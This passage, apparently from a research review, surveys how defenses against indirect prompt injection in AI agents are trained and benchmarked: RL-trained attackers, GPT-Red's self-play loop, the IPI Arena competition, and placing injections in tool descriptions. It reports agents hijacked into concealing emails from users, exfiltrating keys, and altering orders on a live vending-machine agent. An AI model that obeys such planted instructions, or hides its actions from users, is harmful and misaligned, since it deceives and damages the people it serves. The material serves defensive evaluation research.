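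The same four researchers later compared training sets directly in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran three automated attackers against Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 560 cases from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with different tasks. They then trained copies of each model on each attacker's successful injections, using two methods. Supervised training makes the model imitate safe behavior, and reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

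Two of the attackers were RL-Hammer and PISmith, which earn reward mainly for successful attacks. Both also have a reward term that encourages variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied such terms by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text while repeating the same strategy.

The third attacker earns an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before. A language model writes a short explanation of how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm condenses the explanations into a list of recurring strategies. The extra reward for a new injection is

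r = s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the injection hijacked the agent and 0 if not, and E, between 0 and 1, is how fully the strategies on the list explain it. A successful injection that the list mostly explains, with E = 0.75, earns 0.25. A success that the list can't explain at all earns 1. The software rebuilds the list regularly without dropping old strategies, so the attacker gains little by returning to them.

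The team tested every trained copy on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that it had not trained on. One was a static attack that imitates the formatting of a chat, and the others were two searches, TAP and a version of the one by Nasr and colleagues, with up to 250 and 248 attempts per case. The table gives the ASR of whichever attack did best against each copy:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on the third attacker's attacks |
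|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training cases and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%, but training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons between them. However, with 40 cases, one case is 2.5 points, and only the first row shows a difference of more than two cases.

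Training on the third attacker's injections gave the lowest ASR in all four rows. That fits the claim that variety matters, but the same attacker also supplied the most injections (8,299 for Qwen3-4B, against 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer). A jailbreak study by Dabas and co-workers, cited in *AutoPI*, kept the training set size fixed and still found that covering more kinds of attack improved resistance to unseen ones.

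An experiment in the earlier paper also suggests that defenses fit themselves to known attacks. He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on static attacks only and another on varied injections from a search. The search by Nasr and colleagues then succeeded in 50.0% of cases against the first copy and 17.5% against the second. The paper also reports a fall from 26.0% to 4.19% on held-out templates, but the 4.19% is doubtful because another table lists the same value, and the same figure for user tasks completed under attack, for a model trained differently.

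These results are the best counterargument to the worry about overfitting. Training on a broad public ensemble may make an agent safer, which would be a good outcome of publishing it. But a real gain and an overfitted defense both lower the ensemble's ASR, so evaluators need attacks outside the ensemble to tell them apart.

Even *PIPETTE* tested only "iterative-adaptive" outside attacks, its term for attacks that refine an injection over repeated attempts. The paper calls attackers who know the defense "defense-adaptive" and assumes that the attacker has this knowledge, but both of the outside attack searches ran with their public instructions and received no information about the defense. Against these searches, the full PIPETTE defense, which adds its own training method, had an ASR of 0% to 10% on three models. This is good evidence that the defense resists two fixed procedures with a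 small attacker model, but it is no evidence about attacks designed for PIPETTE.

### Why the ranking matters more than the score

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't directly measure real-world risk, because it depends on the number of attempts, the attacker's goals and the attacker model, all of which testers set by convention. If a test understated every defense's ASR by half, the defense with the lowest score would still be the strongest. But overfitting lowers some scores more than others. Suppose a strong attacker would break defense A in 40% of cases and defense B in 20%. If only A's developer had trained on the public attacks, the test might report 3% for A and 12% for B, and a buyer would pick the weaker defense.

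Results in the earlier paper by He and colleagues show how far a ranking can shift. In the table below, the static column averages five of the templates over 420 cases each, and the search column averages six automated attackers over the 40 vulnerable cases. The agent's model is Qwen3-4B.

| Defense | Average ASR, static templates | Average ASR, six searches |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
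| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |

The two columns use different cases, so only the order within each is comparable. PIGuard ranks first of the seven defenses on the static templates and last under the searches, where it did no better than having no defense. It also went from first to last when the team used Llama 3.1 8B. The other six defenses moved less, with two of their 15 pairs switching places on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama 3.1 8B. The static test was therefore fairly reliable for ranking those six on Qwen3-4B and less so on Llama 3.1 8B, but its ranking of PIGuard was badly wrong on both.

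Models can rank differently depending on where an attacker puts an injection, even when the text stays the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and planted identical text either in a tool's output, where AgentDojo normally puts it, or in the tool's description. The description tells the agent what the tool is for, and a dishonest supplier could write it. Gemini 3 Flash had an ASR of 8.8% with the injection in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. GPT-4.1 had 54.9% and 6.8%, respectively.

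The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs switched order when the injection moved. A standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's τ, subtracts the pairs that switch from the pairs that don't and divides by the total:

τ = (43 − 35) / 78 ≈ 0.10.

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0, so a model's rank with one placement was almost no help in predicting its rank with the other.

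The effect is smaller for a test that uses both placements. When Sakib and colleagues compared the usual ranking with one based on each model's worse result, only 15 of the 78 model pairs switched order. Testing tool outputs alone understated the worse result by 9.1 points on average, but the median was 1.4 points, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the average. An ensemble could cover both placements by running each attack just once more, which would guard against a few very large errors.

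The same study found that spotlighting and repeating the user's request greatly lowered the ASR for injections in tool outputs, the usual placement, but left agents much more exposed to injections in tool descriptions. A defense that reads the descriptions and removes unneeded tools lowered the ASR for both. Spotlighting's designers may have concentrated on tool outputs because real attackers use them, but the effect on a leaderboard resembles overfitting, since the defense is strongest against the placement the benchmark tests.

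### Fitting to strings and fitting to a procedure

Developers can easily fit a defense to a static attack set by training on its strings, or on enough variations to cover each template. Ma and colleagues point out that a defense can also score well by reacting to superficial features of those strings. Published collections make such fitting easier. AutoPI's developers are releasing its successful injections, labeled by technique, as training data for agents. That is a good use for them, but once developers have trained on an injection, it no longer tests a defense well.

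A fixed procedure writes new injections for each agent, so memorizing old ones gains a developer less. A developer could still exploit regularities in how the procedure works:

- **Its habits.** AutoDojo's writer chooses from a short menu of styles, each with notes on which defenses it tends to get past. Two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples that its writer sees, and nearly all of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. An agent that learned to distrust claims of authority and nothing else could do very well against CtH.
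- **Its feedback.** A defense that blocks all of AutoDojo's starting texts leaves the search with nothing to rank, which is the equivalent of gradient masking. A defense could also hide the detector score that some searches use.
- **Its attacker model.** A language model has favorite phrasings, so a filter trained on thousands of its injections might learn to recognize the writer instead of the attack. Attacker models also sometimes refuse to write injections, and an agent whose replies mentioned a security test might provoke more refusals.

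Rewording the attacks will reveal a defense that has memorized strings. A defense fitted to an attack procedure would also resist the reworded attacks if they had the same patterns, so the tester needs a second procedure with different starting texts, feedback and writers. An ensemble partly provides this because a defense has to stop every attacker in it. An ensemble protects less against this kind of fitting if its attackers share a component. In AutoPI's comparison, AutoPI, PIMiner and AutoDojo all used Qwen3.6-35B to write injections, so a filter that recognized that model's style might have stopped all three.

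### Hidden and refreshed attackers

Maintainers could make it harder to fit defenses to the test by keeping some starting texts, strategies or attacker models secret and running the official test themselves. The test would then lose some of the openness that made AutoAttack useful, because developers couldn't reproduce the full score before submitting. Developers could also gradually fit their defenses to the secret parts by submitting many versions and seeing each result, so maintainers would have to limit submissions or report hidden results rarely.

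Maintainers could also refresh the attackers. AutoDojo accepts a new attack as either a starting text or a short description added to its menu, with no change to the search. For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, maintainers could broaden the training data. *PISmith* (2026) reports that doing so raised its attacker's average ASR against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign from 87% to 99% with one attempt per case. With ten attempts, ASR was already 100% before the change. A refresh could therefore matter a good deal when a test allows few attempts but hardly at all when it allows many. Maintainers would release each refresh as a new numbered edition.

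Tracking technique coverage would let maintainers replace every attack text and still check that each technique was tested fairly, because the catalogue lists ways of building an injection, not particular texts. Reporting results for each technique would also help expose a defense that had learned only the common ones. Developers could train on the whole catalogue, but a defense that resisted fresh examples of all 34 techniques would have learned far more than a set of known attack texts.

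### No clear case of fitting to a search yet

None of these experiments shows a defense overfitting to a frozen search procedure. In both studies by He and colleagues, the models learned from texts that a search had already produced. Running a search again on the trained model can produce different texts, and this was the kind of attack that kept working.

The earlier paper comes closest to testing this. He and colleagues trained their finished defense, RETA, on injections from an attacker that uses reinforcement learning, much as RL-Hammer does. They then tested it with six searches, including RL-Hammer. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer broke none of the 40 cases, and the search by Nasr and colleagues broke three. The difference could come from overfitting to RL-Hammer's procedure or from RL-Hammer being a weaker attacker. On the undefended model, RL-Hammer had broken only 17.5% of the cases, the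 fewest of the six, compared with 57.5% for the search by Nasr and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer broke one case and the other search broke two.

The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence so far. AutoDojo and AutoPI both appeared in 2026, and neither is a standard evaluation the way AutoAttack is on RobustBench, so developers have had little time and little reason to tune a defense to them. Even AutoAttack's longer record contains mostly accidental failures and hardly any evidence of deliberate tuning.

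Researchers could test directly whether defenses overfit to an attack procedure. They could train one copy of a model against repeated runs of AutoDojo and another against repeated runs of AutoPI, then attack both copies with both searches. Overfitting would show up as each copy resisting the attacker it trained against much better than the other attacker, after adjusting for the attackers' different strengths. The AutoPI paper proposes a related comparison as future work, in which models trained on different attackers' injections, with equal training budgets, would face attacks that none of them had seen.

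## How AI developers and public competitions test for injection

The companies that build the strongest agents can attack them before release, with far more compute than most academic groups have. Three of these companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test on the IPI Arena scenarios, a shared set of cases from a public competition. Two of them also replay a fixed set of attacks on those scenarios. All three have built their own stronger attackers, which they mostly keep private.

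### The competition behind IPI Arena

Gray Swan, a security firm, ran the competition for three weeks in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the event. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also supplied entries for public benchmarks and leaderboards, though it covered harmful content as well as agents.

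IPI Arena has 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent uses tools such as a shop's or a clinic's software, in 15 it writes code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and the contestant fills in one slot in a document that the agent is about to read. In one scenario, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the contestant controls part of a marketing email. The contestant tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

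The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. The attack had to succeed within a single agent turn.

An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid what had happened from the user. The organizers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this data.

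The concealment rule lowers the ASR a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the grader in only about half of those, giving the published ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, 0.5%. Its replies passed in 23.7% of the cases where it had acted, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company that cares more about whether money is stolen than whether the theft is hidden would want the higher figures.

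Those ASRs are shares of attempts, and the results look very different when counted by scenario. Contestants broke all 37 scenarios in the main rounds at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13 of the 37 (35.1%) against Claude Opus 4.5. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

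The comparison between models is imperfect because contestants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people found a large share of the successes. The organizers also switched off extended reasoning for all but three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro among the exceptions. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.5% to 8.5%, since 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models.

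Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because the contestants knew more than a real attacker usually would. That is reasonable for everyday risk, but a better attacker with the same knowledge could exceed the bound. OpenAI later reported a much higher success rate on a copy of these scenarios.

### From winning entries to a replayed set

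Dziemian and colleagues then turned the entries into a static attack set. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 texts in all, and replayed them on the 13 models and two others. Models without image support skipped the screenshot scenarios. With one run of each text, the ASR was 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open model, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

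The origin of an attack made a large difference to how well it worked elsewhere:

| Model on which the attack first worked | ASR on Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

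Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely work on robust ones. Only 44 of the 2,679 texts came from attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, so the set consists mostly of attacks that a strong model can resist. Replaying those 44 alone would have given every other model an attack success rate of at least 44%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the full set was 16%.

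The replay also makes models released after the competition look somewhat better than equally robust older ones. Dziemian and colleagues tested each of the original 13 models without removing the texts that had been selected because they worked on that model, and newer models have no such texts in the set. About 67 texts worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of them must have come from the 44 selected for having worked on it.

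The public can download the scenarios and the scoring software, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which succeeded against Qwen and failed against every commercial model. Gray Swan offers to run the full set on request. Each participating developer received the attacks against its own models and against open ones. Limiting the release keeps most of the strong attacks out of public training data, but a developer could train on the attacks it received and then score well on the replay without becoming much safer, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

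According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition in their own reports, while OpenAI uses the same benchmark. This is probably the closest agents have come to a common test. In one result, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

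Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, because they think static benchmarks go out of date quickly. Gray Swan has since run it more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty in which outsiders attack complete agent products. Frequent rounds keep the attacks current but make scores from different rounds harder to compare.

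### What developers add to the replay

None of the three developers relies on the replay alone. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted in *AutoPI*, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. It therefore also tests coding and computer use with attackers that adapt to the target's behaviour, in a setup that deliberately favours the attacker.

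An earlier Anthropic post on its browser extension describes one such attacker, which tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts per environment. It is a search procedure, and the post doesn't describe anyone redesigning it for each defense. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate against browser agents using Claude Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

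Anthropic also found overly narrow training in its own work. Early versions of Opus 5.5 learned to recognize injections in tool results, which made them more likely to obey instructions planted in text that the user pastes into the conversation. A test with attacks only in tool results would have shown an improvement.

Google DeepMind has built automated attackers since at least early 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a range of them, which the company ran on successive Gemini models to track robustness. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one attacker, a version of TAP, as seeing only the text the target produces. Another, Actor Critic, can also use the target's probability scores, which outsiders often can't get from a commercial product.

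According to *AutoPI*'s summary of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, Google DeepMind observes that new models soon score so well on static benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. The company also found that a search rewarded only for success keeps going back to what has worked before, so it now rewards its attacker for finding new ways to manipulate a model and gives no credit for rewording old ones.

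In the company's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the general search broke 40% of the scenarios, while the attacker limited to one kind of structural spoofing broke 64%.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI went the furthest in building an attacker. It had already used reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It then trained a language model, GPT-Red, to write injections, using about as much compute as its largest comparable training runs for ordinary products.

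Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a process called self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. One round goes as follows:

1. The software picks a task for an agent, one of the defending models, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original content of the tool result or file that it may change. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises.
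3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if it changes something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The software inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which give the defenders harder examples to learn from. OpenAI needed a varied group of defenders for this to work. According to *AutoPI*, GPT-Red settled into a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defender. OpenAI also says that models trained on small collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them, which is the same concern critics have about a fixed ensemble.

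OpenAI reports in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In one case, it got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is unusually good evidence that attacks found by automated search can work on a live system, although GPT-Red had a description of the system and first practised on a close simulated copy.

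OpenAI also built a replica of IPI Arena and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 on it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios, so the result suggests that the model's skills carry over to new ones.

Comparing GPT-Red with the 13% figure for people may exaggerate its lead over them. In the original competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest share of scenarios broken, at 35.1%, so the contestants together should have broken at least that share against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's figure for people must measure something narrower, or its replica must differ from the original in some important way. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack, which suggests that the 13% may describe single human attacks and not the best that hundreds of people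 could manage. Nasr and colleagues found that a large group of contestants beat their automated search, and that finding may still hold for a large enough group.

### A defender scored by its own sparring partner

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red to test the trained model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself instead of in a document. For one type of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered, the ASR fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary capabilities did not decline and that it did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

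These are large improvements, but the model had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the gain may be specific to that attacker. OpenAI also cites other tests. On the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. It also resisted more than 97% of attacks on several indirect-injection benchmarks, though OpenAI describes those benchmarks as saturated.

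### Can anyone compare the companies' figures?

The published figures differ in who attacks, how often, and what the percentage counts:

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | The percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI Arena competition | People | Varied, about 320 on average against Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts |
| Replay of the IPI Arena set | 2,679 saved texts | One run of each text | Texts |
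| Claude browser extension | Anthropic's private search | 100 | Attacks |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind's private search | 150 | Scenarios |
| GPT-5.1 on the IPI Arena replica | GPT-Red | Several test queries, then one final attack | Scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections | GPT-Red | Same | Attacks |

The differences in the last column alone make most comparisons meaningless. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5's result was 0.5% counted by attempts and 35.1% counted by scenarios, a seventyfold difference for the same model, attackers and attacks. Comparing Google's 40% with Anthropic's share of attacks would show almost nothing about which company's agent is safer.

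Equal attempt budgets wouldn't solve the problem either. Wallace and colleagues gave two versions of an attacker the same number of queries to the target. One made independent attempts, and the other refined its attack after each result. The second had a higher ASR, and its advantage grew with the budget. Attackers also differ in their access to the target. GPT-Red often has access to the probability the target assigned to each token of its reply, and Google's Actor Critic uses such scores, while contestants in the public competition saw only what the agent did.

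Comparisons within one company are more reliable, because the company can run the same attacker on its old and new models. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 probably reflects a real improvement on that test. Companies mostly present their results this way, so the alarming numbers tend to describe models they have already replaced. Google DeepMind's result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is more informative than most because it shows a large weakness in a recent model.

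All of this evidence is self-reported, and companies have an interest in making their agents look secure. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red, though OpenAI has a good reason not to release a model trained to attack agents. The existing outside tests are consistent with the companies' claims, at least for Anthropic. The four public attackers in the *AutoPI* comparison broke few of the cases on Claude Haiku 5.5, but they were much weaker than the private ones.

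### Government institutes

Government institutes are well placed to check the companies' figures because they already have much of the material they need. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the IPI Arena scenarios, and staff from the institute and from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, are among the paper's authors. Both institutes received the full set of competition attacks, whereas each company received only part. Either institute could run the same attacks on every company's agents, with the same attempt budget and the same rule for counting a success, and publish the results together. It would also have to run the agents with the same code and tasks, since the UK copy of AgentDojo and the original gave different results for the same model and attack.

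The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems in 2025. Damianakis and Psounis, the developers of AutoPI, group it with lists that sort injections by the attacker's goal, the route to the agent or the attacker's access, rather than by how the text works on the model. NIST does list techniques for direct prompting, but the categories overlap, so testers could not use them to measure which techniques an ensemble has covered. Common terms would still help companies state what their attackers knew and how many attempts they had.
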